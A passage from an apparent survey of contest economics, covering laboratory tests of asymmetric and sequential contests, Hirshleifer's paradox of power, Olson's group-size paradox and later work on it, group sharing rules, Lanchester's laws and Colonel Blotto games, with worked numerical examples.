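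Fonseca (2009), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, got less encouraging results for favourites. Pairs of subjects at Royal Holloway, University of London, competed for a prize of 200 units over 30 rounds and were randomly re-paired each round. Each subject had 300 units to spend per round. In the unequal contests, each unit spent added seven balls to a bag for the strong player and three for the weak player, and a computer drew one ball to decide the winner. In some sessions the two players chose their spending simultaneously, and in others the strong player went first.

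| | Predicted | Average in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player, both at once | 42 | 62 |
| Weak player, both at once | 42 | 61 |
| Strong player, leading | 86 | 64 |

In theory, a strong player who moves first should spend 86, just enough to keep the weak player out, compared with 42 when both players choose at the same time. Strong players who moved first actually spent 64 on average, not significantly different from what strong players spent in the simultaneous game. Subjects spent more than predicted in the simultaneous game and less than predicted when moving first, so little of the predicted increase appeared.

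The weak players' replies fell into two groups. In 39% of observations, the leader bid between 60 and 100 and the weak player bid nothing or almost nothing. Other weak players replied with very large bids, which lost them money on average. Fonseca tried to explain these bids by a dislike of being behind, but even an extreme dislike couldn't account for the largest ones. Some of those who dropped out also made a mistake, since the best reply to a bid of 64 is about 23. Strong players earned somewhat more when they led than when both players moved at the same time, though the difference was only weakly significant.

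Fonseca's weak players never moved first, so the study did not test the case that matters most here, in which a weak player spends little and waits to see whether the strong player will spend less in response.

An earlier experiment gives some reason for caution about that. Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000), in *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking*, had equally strong players move in turn. According to Fonseca (2007), in an earlier version of the same article, the rules raised each bid to the power of 8, so a player who spent 20% more than the other would win about 81% of the time. In theory, the first player should profit by spending enough to keep the second one out. The subjects did not behave like this, and the second player had the advantage.

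Leaders tended to bid either very aggressively or very tamely. Some followers matched a tame bid, while others took advantage of it. Weimann and colleagues conclude that the players couldn't reach the fair and efficient outcome because the second player could exploit the first. At a decisiveness of 8, a leader who holds back tempts the follower to bid more. The temptation is much smaller at a decisiveness of 1, because bidding 20% more than the leader raises the follower's chance of winning only to about 55%.

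Brookins and colleagues come closer to testing an underdog that moves first. Their subjects also moved in turn, but the contest was an ordinary lottery (m = 1), and either player could value the prize more than the other. In some sessions players knew each other's values, and in others they knew only their own.

On average, leaders bid half of what the prize was worth to them, far more than is optimal in theory. A leader who values the prize at 100 and faces a rival who values it at 300 should bid 8.3, the same amount that the weak side spends in the running example. If the weak side in the islands dispute instead bid half the prize's value, it would spend 50 on 16.7 units of patrols, and the strong side would reply with 24.2 units. The weak side would win about 41% of the time, but after paying its costs it would be 9.2 worse off on average than if it had stayed out.

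Followers also used simple rules. Whatever the prize was worth to them, they often dropped out, matched the leader's bid or bid slightly more. If a follower always matched the leader's bid, the leader would have an even chance however little it spent, so restraint would be more profitable than it is in theory. The subjects who led don't seem to have taken advantage of this. Brookins and colleagues ran no simultaneous contests for comparison, so their results can't show whether leading made underdogs spend less.

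Whether people choose the predicted order of moves is a separate question from how they behave once in it. In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) let pairs of firms in a laboratory market decide when to set their output. Theory predicted that one would lead and the other follow, but this was extremely rare, and the firms often ended up with the outcome of the simultaneous game. Each firm in such a market would rather lead, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a strong side in a contest would willingly let a weak one move first.

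*Fight or Flight*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, provides better support for early moves by the weaker side. Each player knew only its own strength and could fight, flee or wait. A player whose opponent fled without a battle received a bonus on top of the prize. For intermediate bonuses, the theory predicts that weaker players will flee before others start to fight, which prevents some battles. The experiment supported the theory's main predictions. However, these players were leaving the contest rather than spending a little in the hope that a stronger rival would spend less.

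## Why the poorer side often fights harder

The small claimant in the running example was weak because a unit of effort cost it three times as much as it cost its rival. A side can also be weak because it has less to spend, even if its arms are as cheap and as good as its rival's. Economists usually study this with models in which the two sides fight over what they produce, so whatever a side spends on arms leaves less to fight over.

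Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, starts from a remark by Vilfredo Pareto that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating what others have produced. The guns-and-butter model makes this a choice about a budget. Take two neighbouring countries whose farms and factories are within each other's reach. Side 1 has resources R1 and side 2 has R2. Each divides its resources between arms (G1 and G2) and production, and both decide at the same time. If every unit they keep out of arms yields one unit of output, together they produce

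R1 + R2 − G1 − G2.

The winner takes all of it, and the ratio form gives the chances of winning. Side 1's expected payoff is therefore

p1 × (R1 + R2 − G1 − G2),

and side 2's is the same with p2 in place of p1.

As in the islands dispute, p1 can also be the share that side 1 gets in a settlement. "Fighting harder" in this model means arming more, whether or not war follows. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) presents a version in which two states repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack, and under some conditions neither ever attacks.

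### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones, because they have reason to put relatively more into fighting. This is a paradox because one might expect the richer side to buy more arms, win more often and become richer still.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each side arms with m/(m + 1) times the average of the two sides' resources, provided the poorer side has that much. If m = 1 and the two countries have 100 units between them, the average is 50 and each side arms with 25, whether they start with 50 each or with 70 and 30.

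If the two sides start with 90 and 10 units, the poorer side can't put 25 into arms. It puts in all 10, and the richer side's best response is to put in 21.6.

| | Rich side (70) | Poor side (30) | Rich side (90) | Poor side (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 25 | 25 | 21.6 | 10 |
| Part of its resources spent on arms | 36% | 83% | 24% | 100% |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 68% | 32% |
| Expected payoff | 25 | 25 | 46.8 | 21.6 |

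In what Hirshleifer called the strong form of the paradox, both sides end up with equal shares, as they do when they start with 70 and 30. In the weak form, the gap narrows but doesn't close. For example, when the sides start with 90 and 10, the rich side has nine times as much as the poor side before the contest and can expect to get about 2.2 times as much from it.

The poor side can improve its relative position and still end up worse off. If each country could safely keep its own output, neither would need arms, and the one with 30 would have 30 instead of 25. It loses 5 to the contest, and its rich neighbour loses 45. But the country with 10 more than doubles what it had. With these numbers, a side gains from insecurity only if it starts with less than 25.

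### Why the poor side spends so much

Suppose both countries put half their resources into arms, giving the rich one 35 units of arms and the poor one 15. Together they produce 50, and the poor one has a 30% chance of winning.

If the poor side moves one more unit from production into arms, joint output falls by 1. The poor side had only a 30% chance of keeping that unit of output, so it loses 0.3 on average. The extra arms raise its chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points, which is worth 0.7. The rich side expects to keep 70% of the output, so it would lose 0.7 and gain only 0.3 from another unit of arms. The poor side therefore arms more and the rich side less, until both have 25 units of arms and each would lose as much as it gained by adding another.

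When m = 1, side 1's payoff simplifies to 100 × p1 − G1. This is the same as its payoff in the earlier contest between a rich and a poor nation for an outside prize of 100, where wealth made no difference until the poor nation ran out of money.

With resources of 70 and 30, the two countries arm as equal claimants would. Equal claimants can't gain by moving first, so being poorer doesn't by itself give a side a reason to hold back.

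Holding back doesn't help when the rich side has 90 and the poor side has 10 either, even if the poor side can commit its arms first and openly. If it armed with 5 instead of 10, the rich side would cut its own arms from 21.6 to 17.4. But the poor side's expected payoff would also fall from 21.6 to 17.4, because its lower chance of winning would outweigh the gain from extra output. It does best to arm with everything it has. The small claimant in the islands dispute could gain from restraint because its effort was so expensive.

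### When wealth wins

Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relatively only when conflict is decisive enough. The countries with 70 and 30 show how this happens.

| Decisiveness (m) | Rich side's arms | Poor side's arms | Rich side's chance of winning | Rich side's payoff | Poor side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
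| 1.5 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 30 | 55% | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 37.6 | 30 | 71% | 23.1 | 9.4 |

As m rises to 1.5, a lead in arms becomes more valuable, and both sides increase their arms by the same amount. At 1.5, the poor side has put everything into arms. If m rises further, only the rich side can add arms, so it pulls ahead. But its expected share stays at or below the 70% it started with until m reaches about 3.8, so the weak form of the paradox holds up to that point.

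Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, was more decisive in this sense than wars between the feudal levies of medieval Europe. If so, changes in how armies fought would have favoured rich states. But he offers this as an illustration and doesn't estimate m for either period.

Wealth can also matter before the poor side runs out of resources. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that the strong form depends on the sides being indifferent to risk and on their outputs simply adding up. If they dislike risk, or each side's production makes the other's more valuable, the richer side usually arms more and wins more often.

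Hirshleifer's own model allows for this second possibility. As Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, restates it, joint output is proportional to

(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s,

where E1 and E2 are the resources that the sides put into production. When s = 1, this is the plain sum used so far, and a higher s means that the two kinds of production depend more on each other. With s = 2, m = 1 and resources of 70 and 30, the rich side arms with 26.9 and the poor side with 19.1. The poor side now arms less because its production is scarce, so each unit it withdraws does more damage to joint output. The rich side wins 58% of the time, which is still well below 70%, and the poor side still spends the larger part of its resources on arms (64% against 38%).

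### Poor at producing

A country can have plenty of land and labour but get little output from them. In the guns-and-butter model, this low productivity makes it stronger in war, because it gives up less output for each unit of arms.

Suppose each side has 50 units of resources, but one produces four units of output from each unit and the other only one. With m = 1, the formulas in Garfinkel and Skaperdas imply that the productive side puts 20.8 units into arms and the unproductive side 41.7. The unproductive side wins two times in three and expects a payoff of 83.3, against 41.7 for its rival. If each could safely keep its own output, the unproductive side would have 50 and the productive side 200.

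Skaperdas compares this with the tribal federations of Central Asia, which repeatedly conquered richer, more settled states from Rome to China. The historian Ibn Khaldun based a theory of history on such conquests, in which the conquerors also grow soft and are then conquered by the next group. Within societies, Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in kings, lords and knights, who owed their living standards more to coercion than to what they produced.

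Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, because productive states have often been powerful too. Under more general assumptions about production, the less productive side is not necessarily stronger, but becoming more productive still tends to reduce a side's power. Skaperdas also cites work by Francisco Gonzalez on countries that would be better off refusing a superior technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put them at a disadvantage against their rivals.

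### The laboratory test

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. Some subjects kept the same partner, while others got a new one at random each round. The researchers compared the subjects' choices with the Nash equilibrium and with a cooperative outcome that would give the group a larger total income. In the example with 70 and 30, if both sides cooperated fully, neither would arm, and output would be 100 instead of 50.

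The choices were overwhelmingly closer to the Nash equilibrium, and the experiments supported the paradox of power. Still, the subjects cooperated somewhat more than the equilibrium predicts. The extra cooperation was greater among subjects with fixed partners, and greater in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. When one subject departed from the equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction. Durham and colleagues think the subjects were learning to cooperate.

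In these experiments, a poor player who armed less than the equilibrium predicts may therefore have been responding to a partner who also armed less. In a related experiment, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that subjects put considerably less into appropriation when they met repeatedly. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, though often only after substantial early conflict.

### Inside groups and between them

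Developed societies have so often conquered less developed ones, which is puzzling if poor and unproductive sides fight harder. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) explain this with a model in which members of a group fight each other over its resources but cooperate against other groups.

Less productive members have the advantage within a group because they give up less output when they invest in weapons, but a more productive group has the advantage over other groups because it can mobilise resources for war more easily. Unproductive individuals can therefore live well in a society that is strong because its other members are productive. In an extension of the model, a group whose members differ more in productivity may even do better against outsiders.

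The paradox fails both between communities and within them in Bakshi and Dasgupta's model from *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision*. Two communities, each with a rich, a middling and a poor member, compete for a fixed sum such as foreign aid or mineral revenue, and at the same time the members of each community compete over its share. Their existing wealth is secure, unlike in the guns-and-butter model. Afterwards they can choose to pay towards something their whole community enjoys, such as a religious festival or a park.

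If the rich member pays for the park, the others lose part of it when they take that member's money. They therefore have less reason to fight within their own community and more reason to fight the other community. Better-off individuals do better in the internal contest, as do better-off communities in the external one.

The poorer members make little effort inside the community because they share in what the rich member buys, not out of discouragement or strategic restraint.

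Bakshi and Dasgupta also doubt that poor people always give up less by fighting. People who earn little may also be less effective in a conflict, since modern armies need skilled technicians and lobbying groups need good lawyers. And people who are rich because of inherited land or financial assets aren't necessarily more productive with their time. Bakshi and Dasgupta cite Eric Hobsbawm's account of British volunteers for the South African War of 1899–1902. Working-class enlistment rose and fell with unemployment, as expected if men with less to give up are readier to fight, but enlistment among the lower-middle and white-collar classes didn't.

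Studies of real groups disagree about how income gaps affect conflict. According to Bakshi and Dasgupta's review, Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found evidence that a group is more likely to start a conflict the further its income is from that of other groups. Anirban Mitra and Debraj Ray, however, found that Hindu–Muslim conflict in India intensifies when the income gap narrows. Neither result tests the paradox directly, because that would require knowing how much each side put into the fight and what it gained.

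### When only one side's output is at stake

In the guns-and-butter model, the poor side can win everything the rich side produces. Durham and colleagues mention Vietnam as a small nation that defeated a larger one, but the Vietnamese communists had no prospect of capturing American farms and factories.

Hentschel, Hodler and Yektas (2015), in *Wars of Conquest and Independence*, changed the model to fit such wars. In their version, only the defender's output is at stake, and the attacker keeps its own whatever happens. The same holds when a region tries to secede, with the central government in the attacker's role. The right-hand column shows the results of the paper's formulas when a rich country with 70 attacks a poor one with 30, m = 1, and both are equally good at fighting and producing.

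| | Both sides' output at stake | Only the poor side's output at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Rich side's arms | 25 | 5.1 |
| Poor side's arms | 25 | 8.3 |
| Poor side's chance of winning | 50% | 62% |
| Rich side's expected payoff | 25 | 73.2 |
| Poor side's expected payoff | 25 | 13.4 |

Both sides arm much less because there is less to win. The attacker cuts back further because each unit of arms now means giving up a unit of output that it was certain to keep. Making the attacker richer wouldn't change how much either side arms, but doubling its productivity would lower its chance of winning from 38% to 27%, because it would give up even more output for each unit of arms.

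The weak side in the islands dispute eventually gave up against a stronger opponent, but the defender here arms more as the attacker does, up to half its resources. When defeat is likely, most of what the defender produces will go to the attacker anyway, so it loses little by making arms instead. If the attacker's weapons were twice as effective, the defender would raise its arms from 8.3 to 10 and still have an even chance of winning.

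Hentschel and colleagues think these incentives help explain why the Vietnamese communists defeated the United States and the Afghan mujahideen defeated the Soviet Union. The evidence is thin. An attacker that wins 38% of the time will win many wars, so a few cases can't test the model. Their examples also include defeats, such as those of the Aztecs by Spain and of the separatists in northern Sri Lanka.

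In this war the poor side is the favourite, so the rich side gains by holding back. If the attacker commits first, it does best to cut its arms from 5.1 to 2.3. The defender then lowers its own from 8.3 to 6.3, and both are better off. If the defender commits first, it does best to arm with 15, just enough to make any attack unprofitable, so it keeps the 15 units it produces. Hentschel and colleagues state in a footnote that the outcome would be the same in either order, but these figures, which follow from their own payoff formulas, show that it differs.

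They also consider a country that can promise never to counter-attack, perhaps by signing treaties or holding only defensive weapons. Because the country then can't seize its rival's output, both sides arm less and the defender's odds improve. With equal technology, the promise benefits the defender only if the attacker has less than about 79% of the defender's resources. A country with resources of 60 facing an attacker with 40 would raise its expected payoff from 25 to 26.8. The country with 30 facing one with 70 does better to keep the means of striking back, because the promise would cut its payoff from 25 to 13.4.

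## When the larger group is the weaker one

Many sides consist of people or firms who decide separately how much to contribute. Suppose two associations of boat owners compete for fishing rights around the islands. One has 4 members and the other has 16, and the owners are otherwise alike. The contest follows the ratio form with m = 1, and an association's effort is the sum of its members' contributions.

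Each owner is tempted to free ride, or leave the effort to the others, because an owner who works harder does all of the extra work but gets only part of the gain. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding harms large groups most, so small ones are better at getting what they want. In a large group, one member's effort makes less difference, and if members divide the prize, each gets less of it. Vilfredo Pareto had similarly argued that if a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs, that person will fight hard for it and the others will resist weakly.

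Economists call Olson's claim the group-size paradox. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, point out that it fits badly with the old advice to divide and conquer. If small groups were more effective, splitting an opponent into several groups would make it more dangerous. People who want government money would also be expected to form extremely narrow lobbies, but most lobbies appeal to some broad characteristic. In their model, whether Olson is right depends on what the group stands to win and on how quickly a member's costs rise.

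### What one member decides

Let p be a group's chance of winning, X the total effort of both groups, and w what one member gets if the group wins. One more unit of effort raises the group's chance by (1 − p)/X. A member therefore adds effort until

w × (1 − p) / X = the cost of one more unit.

Suppose the prize is a catch quota worth 100, which the winners divide equally, and every unit of effort costs 1. Victory is then worth 25 to a member of the small group and 6.25 to a member of the large one. If pS and pL are the two groups' chances, 1 − pS is the same as pL, so the conditions are

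25 × pL / X = 1 for a member of the small group,

6.25 × pS / X = 1 for a member of the large group.

Together they imply that pS is four times pL, so the small group wins 80% of the time. This is Olson's case.

Now suppose the cost of one more unit, the marginal cost, rises in proportion to effort, so that an owner who has put in x units pays x for the next. Members of the small group each put in a quarter of its effort, pS × X / 4, and members of the large group each put in pL × X / 16. The conditions become

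25 × pL / X = pS × X / 4,

6.25 × pS / X = pL × X / 16.

Multiplying the small group's condition by 4 and the large group's by 16 gives 100 × pL / X = pS × X and 100 × pS / X = pL × X. Both can hold only if pS and pL are equal, so the odds are even. Each member of the large group has a quarter as much to gain and makes a quarter of the effort, but the group has four times as many members.

Finally, suppose the prize is a harbour for the winning association, worth 100 to every member however many there are. If marginal cost still rises in proportion to effort,

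100 × pL / X = pS × X / 4,

100 × pS / X = pL × X / 16.

The small group's condition gives pL/pS = X²/400, and the large group's gives pL/pS = 1600/X². Multiplying the two gives (pL/pS)² = 4, so the large group is twice as likely to win, with a probability of 2/3. Its members still free ride, since each makes half the effort of a member of the small group, but together they make twice the small group's total effort.

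| | Quota, constant unit cost | Quota, rising marginal cost | Harbour, constant unit cost | Harbour, rising marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group's effort | 4 | 5 | 25 | 9.4 |
| Large group's effort | 1 | 5 | 25 | 18.9 |
| Large group's chance of winning | 20% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Payoff of a small-group member | 19 | 11.7 | 43.8 | 30.6 |
| Payoff of a large-group member | 1.2 | 3.1 | 48.4 | 66.0 |

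The third column is Corchón's case, in which a group's effort doesn't depend on its size. The payoffs in that column are calculated on the assumption that members of a group share the effort equally, although nothing in the model requires this.

In the first column, the large group puts in very little because its members free ride, not because they are discouraged or strategically holding back. If both groups acted as single players, each would put in 25 and have a payoff of 25. Free riding in both groups cuts total effort from 50 to 5, which raises the small group's combined payoff to 76 and lowers the large group's to 19. If the large group alone acted as a single player, it would win 80% of the time and have a combined payoff of 64.

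### When Olson's claim fails

Esteban and Ray use the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage it rises when effort rises by 1%. The elasticity is 0 in Olson's case and 1 when marginal cost is proportional to effort. If it is above 1, the larger group wins more often even when members divide the whole prize. With an elasticity of 2, for example, the 16 owners would win the quota about 61% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, the larger group also has the advantage at an elasticity of exactly 1, but the paper's equations give even odds there when the prize is fully divided.

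When the elasticity is below 1, the outcome depends on the kind of prize. Esteban and Ray allow for prizes with a private part, which members divide, and a public part, which every member enjoys in full. The larger group wins more often if the public part makes up a large enough share of what a member of the smaller group stands to gain. A share of one minus the elasticity is always enough, so with an elasticity of 0.5, half is enough. When the groups are large, even a small public part is enough, because each member's slice of the private part is tiny.

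A group can win more often than a smaller rival even though each of its members expects less. In the second column of the table, the two associations are equally likely to win the quota, but each member of the large one expects about a quarter as much as each member of the small one. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups always expect less when the prize is entirely private, and more when it is entirely public.

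Esteban and Ray think rising marginal cost is the normal case. People who give time to a cause have only 24 hours in a day, and people who give money can rarely borrow unlimited amounts for lobbying. Poorer people find it harder to borrow and are more likely to give time, so they expect broad groups in disputes over welfare or job training, and narrow ones in disputes over tariffs or tax cuts, where rich members can pay. Esteban and Ray offer no data on this.

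The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, also found Olson's claim too general, but they looked at the resources needed to provide the prize. If providing it for more people takes more resources, larger groups act less often. If the amount needed hardly depends on the number of people, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few members with the interest and means to start.

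### Rewarding members who do more

An association could reduce free riding by giving a larger share of the quota to members who put in more effort. In *Sequential Choice of Sharing Rules in Collective Contests*, Balart, Flamand and colleagues model two groups that each choose a sharing rule of this kind to maximise their members' combined payoff. They assume that effort has a constant unit cost.

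Each rule sets a weight on effort. At a weight of 0, the winners divide the quota equally, and at 1 they divide it in proportion to effort. A weight above 1 requires a levy. At 1.2, members pay equal amounts totaling 20% of the quota, and the group hands out 120% of the quota in proportion to effort.

For the two associations and a quota worth 100, the formulas give these results:

| | Rules set at the same time | Small group sets its rule first | Large group sets its rule first |
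|---|---|---|---|
| Small group's weight on effort | 1.2 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Large group's weight on effort | 0.96 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small group's chance of winning | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Total effort | 95 | 87.5 | 96.9 |
| Small group's combined payoff | 4 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| Large group's combined payoff | 1 | 6.25 | 1.6 |

Under rules like these, owners compete against their own colleagues as well as the other association. Total effort rises from 5 under equal division to 95 when both groups set their rules at the same time, and the contest uses up almost the whole quota.

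If the small group makes its rule public first, it chooses a lower weight on effort. The large group responds by lowering its own weight, and both groups are better off. The small group's expected winnings fall by 30, but its effort falls by slightly more. If the large group moves first, it raises its weight to drive down the small group's, which increases total effort and leaves the small group worse off. If the groups can choose the order, the small group moves first and the large one waits.

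In this model, the smaller group holds back when it leads, whichever group is the favourite. Here the smaller group is the favourite, winning 80% of the time when the groups set their rules together, and its restraint resembles that of an underdog in the lead.

The result is fragile because it requires both that the associations can charge levies and that the prize is almost entirely private. Without levies, no weight can exceed 1, and the order in which the groups move makes no difference. With groups of 4 and 16, once the public part reaches about 2% of the prize, the large group sets a rule that keeps the small one out of the contest, even if the small group moved first.

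A weak group may even prefer to stay badly organised. Balart and colleagues cite work by Martin Kolmar and Andreas Wagener in which the weaker group sometimes chooses not to end its own free riding, even when it could do so for nothing, because the stronger group would then compete harder.

Balart and colleagues assume that both rules become public before members choose their effort. US law firms similarly report in a directory whether lawyers get bonuses and how many hours they must bill. But a group might prefer to keep its rule secret. In *Do rent-seeking groups announce their sharing rules?*, Baik and Lee (2012) let each of two groups decide beforehand whether to publish its rule. The groups are the same size, but one is the underdog because it values the prize less or has less able members.

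The two groups never both publish in equilibrium, because each would then reward effort heavily to gain an advantage and both would spend a great deal. When the groups are unequal, only one publishes. It could be either group, but both do better if it is the underdog. For groups that value the prize at 100 and 33.3, Baik and Lee's formulas give total efforts of 13.89 and 2.78 when the underdog publishes. These are the same efforts as in the islands dispute when the weak side moved first.

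The favourite has to keep its promise not to publish, even though it would gain by announcing an aggressive rule after seeing the underdog's mild one. If the underdog expects the favourite to break its promise, both groups publish and both are worse off. Baik and Lee suggest that the contest organiser could enforce such promises, or that groups might keep them to protect their reputations.

### Groups in the laboratory

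People in experiments free ride less than these models predict. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* tested Olson's argument with groups of up to 100 subjects. Large groups could provide a public good in the same way as small ones, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. These groups had no rival, so the experiments don't show who would win a contest.

In *Not all Group Members are created Equal* (Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues, 2018), groups of three competed under the ratio form with m = 1. Some groups had three members of medium ability, and others had one member each of low, medium and high ability, so average ability was the same in both types. A unit of effort from an abler member added more to the group's chance of winning. Each contest matched two uniform groups, two mixed groups, or one of each. Every member of the winning group received the same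 sum, V.

If members care only about their own earnings, each group should put in V/4 when the two groups are alike, the same as a single player would. In a mixed group, only the most able member should contribute. When a uniform group meets a mixed one, both should put in less. For instance, if the mixed group's best member is twice as able as anyone in the uniform group, each group's effort should fall from 0.25V to about 0.22V.

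Instead, both kinds of group put in more effort when they met a group of the other kind, and members of all abilities contributed almost equally. The subjects earned less as a result, and earnings within groups became more unequal. Overall effort was well above the prediction for selfish members and close to what members would choose if they maximised their group's joint earnings. For two uniform groups, that is three times the selfish prediction.

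Fallucchi and colleagues link the equal contributions to a sense of fairness. In mixed groups, members of low and medium ability mostly responded to each other's earlier efforts, not the ablest member's. Fallucchi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Roman Sheremeta in which members valued the prize differently. Those members also shared the effort much more equally than theory predicts, but their differences didn't make the contest fiercer.

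Both groups in the 2018 experiment had three members, so it doesn't test whether 4 people beat 16. It does suggest that the 80% in Olson's case depends on selfishness that many subjects don't show.

### Which groups end up in conflict

A group may also have the option not to fight. Mayoral and Ray (2022), in *Groups in conflict*, ask when a group would rather fight the rest of society than accept an equal division. They leave free riding aside and assume that each side's leader can get the same effort from every member, and that the marginal cost of effort rises as effort increases.

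Suppose the prize is private, such as oil revenue, and marginal cost rises in proportion to effort. A group with 10% of the population would win a fight 25% of the time. After subtracting the cost of its effort, its expected gain would be worth 15.6% of the revenue, compared with 10% if the revenue were divided equally per person. With these costs, any group with less than a quarter of the population would rather fight than accept equal division. It would lose more often than it won, but its equal share is so small that fighting is still worthwhile.

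A public prize reverses this. Suppose two groups dispute whether public broadcasting should be religious or secular, and a fair compromise gives each side half the airtime. A group's chance of winning then equals its share of the population. A small group would probably lose a fight, so it accepts half the airtime. With the same costs, only a group with more than about 62% of the population would rather fight.

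To test this, Mayoral and Ray used data on 1,475 ethnic groups in 145 countries from 1960 to 2006, counting a group separately in each country where it lives. A group counted as in conflict in a given year if it fought the state and more than 25 people died in battle. Group size alone had no significant relationship with conflict. The researchers then measured the private prize by the oil under a group's homeland and the public prize by the country's lack of political and civil rights. They reasoned that power is worth more where people have fewer rights.

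Where oil was abundant and rights were strongest, a group one standard deviation larger was about 4% less likely to be in conflict. Where there was no oil and rights were weakest, it was 5.5% more likely. When both prizes were large or both were small, size had no clear effect. The results for private prizes also held when the researchers used mines or the size of the homeland instead of oil. The results for public prizes were somewhat less consistent. In tests that included both kinds of prize, the effect of public prizes was no longer significant if the researchers measured the private prize by land or the public prize by child mortality.

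Oil might instead matter because it pays for weapons that small groups couldn't otherwise afford. Mayoral and Ray reply that this would help small groups catch up with large ones, but it wouldn't explain why small groups were more likely than large ones to fight where oil was plentiful.

The data don't record who started each conflict, and the researchers treat a group that resists the state the same as one that attacks it. The data also don't record how much effort each side made, so they can't show whether large groups suffered from free riding.

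### What numbers are worth in battle

Once fighting starts, the value of extra members depends on how the two sides can reach each other. About a century ago, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two simple cases. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (Panchev and Vitanov, 2008) includes them in a wider family of models.

Under the square law, every fighter can strike all the time, so a side's losses depend only on how many enemies it faces. If both sides' fighters are equally good, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays the same throughout the battle. With 100 against 60, that difference is 10,000 − 3,600 = 6,400. When the smaller side has no one left, the larger side still has √6,400 = 80 fighters.

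Under the linear law, a side's losses also rise with its own numbers, for instance because a crowded force offers more targets. The difference between the two sides' numbers then stays the same, so the larger side is left with 40. Panchev and Vitanov apply the square law to battles of position such as the Somme and Verdun in 1916, and the linear law to what they call a concentrated attack. In their model of an ambush, the two sides' losses follow different rules, and the larger side doesn't always win.

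To match a side four times as numerous, each member of the smaller side would have to be four times as effective under the linear law and 16 times as effective under the square law. Even then, both sides would be destroyed. The laws assume that everyone fights until one side is gone, so they leave out free riding and decisions to hold back.

The square law also supports the advice to divide and conquer. If the 100 fighters arrived in four groups of 25, the 60 could defeat each group in turn and have about 33 left. Under the linear law, dividing the 100 would make no difference, and the larger side would still win with 40 left.

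## Holding back when resources are fixed and there are several battles

In the contests described so far, a side that spends less usually benefits from what it saves. The small claimant keeps its money, and the poor neighbour produces more. But some resources are useless outside the contest. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call a budget of such resources "use-it-or-lose-it". Mortar shells, for example, have no civilian uses, as Klumpp (2021) points out in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, but a shell fired in one battle is not available for the next.

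A side with a budget like this gains nothing by ending the war with shells left over. It can still hold back at one place or time to do more at another. This isn't strategic restraint in the sense used so far, because the side isn't reducing its total effort or trying to make its rival reduce its own.

### Giving up some of the islands

In the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two sides divide fixed forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whichever side sends more forces to a battlefield wins it, and each side tries to win as many battlefields as it can.

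Suppose two sides claim 10 islands of equal value, and the large side has 75 ships and the small side 25. (A ship can divide its time between islands, so fractions are possible.) If the small side sent 2.5 ships to every island, the large side could send 7.5 to each and win all ten. To beat 7.5 ships, the small side has to concentrate its ships, and it has enough to do so at only three islands. But if it always chose the same three, the large side would send more ships there, so both sides have to be unpredictable.

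Roberson and Kvasov (2008) set out the equilibrium in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*. At each island, the large side's force is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15. The small side leaves each island empty two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks a force from the same range. It wins 1.67 islands on average.

These are the same odds as in the all-pay auction with a threefold cost, where the weak side stayed out because fighting gained it nothing on average. Here the weak side uses every ship it has, and when it leaves an island empty, it sends more ships elsewhere. An even spread would also win the small side 1.67 islands on average as long as the large side plays its equilibrium strategy, but the large side would notice and change its strategy.

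With 10 islands, the pattern changes once the small side has less than a fifth of the large side's ships. If the small side has 12.5 ships, it abandons each island four times in five, so it contests only two on average. The large side sends 12.5 ships to each island one time in five, which is enough to hold it against the whole small fleet if ties go to the large side. The small side wins 0.8 islands on average. If the large side had more than ten times as many ships as the small side, it could outnumber the whole small fleet at every island.

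A very weak side would therefore prefer more islands. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010), both sides can add battlefields before they fight. A sufficiently weak side does so, but the strong side never does, because extra battlefields spread the strong side's forces more thinly. By Roberson and Kvasov's formulas, a side with 12.5 ships against 75 wins about 6% of the prize if there are 8 islands, 8% if there are 10 and 8.3% if there are 12. Adding islands beyond 12 doesn't change the small side's share.

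All this depends on the larger force always winning. If each island is instead a contest in the ratio form with m = 1, each extra ship sent there adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. Both sides then do best by spreading their ships evenly, so the small side abandons no island and has a 25% chance at each.

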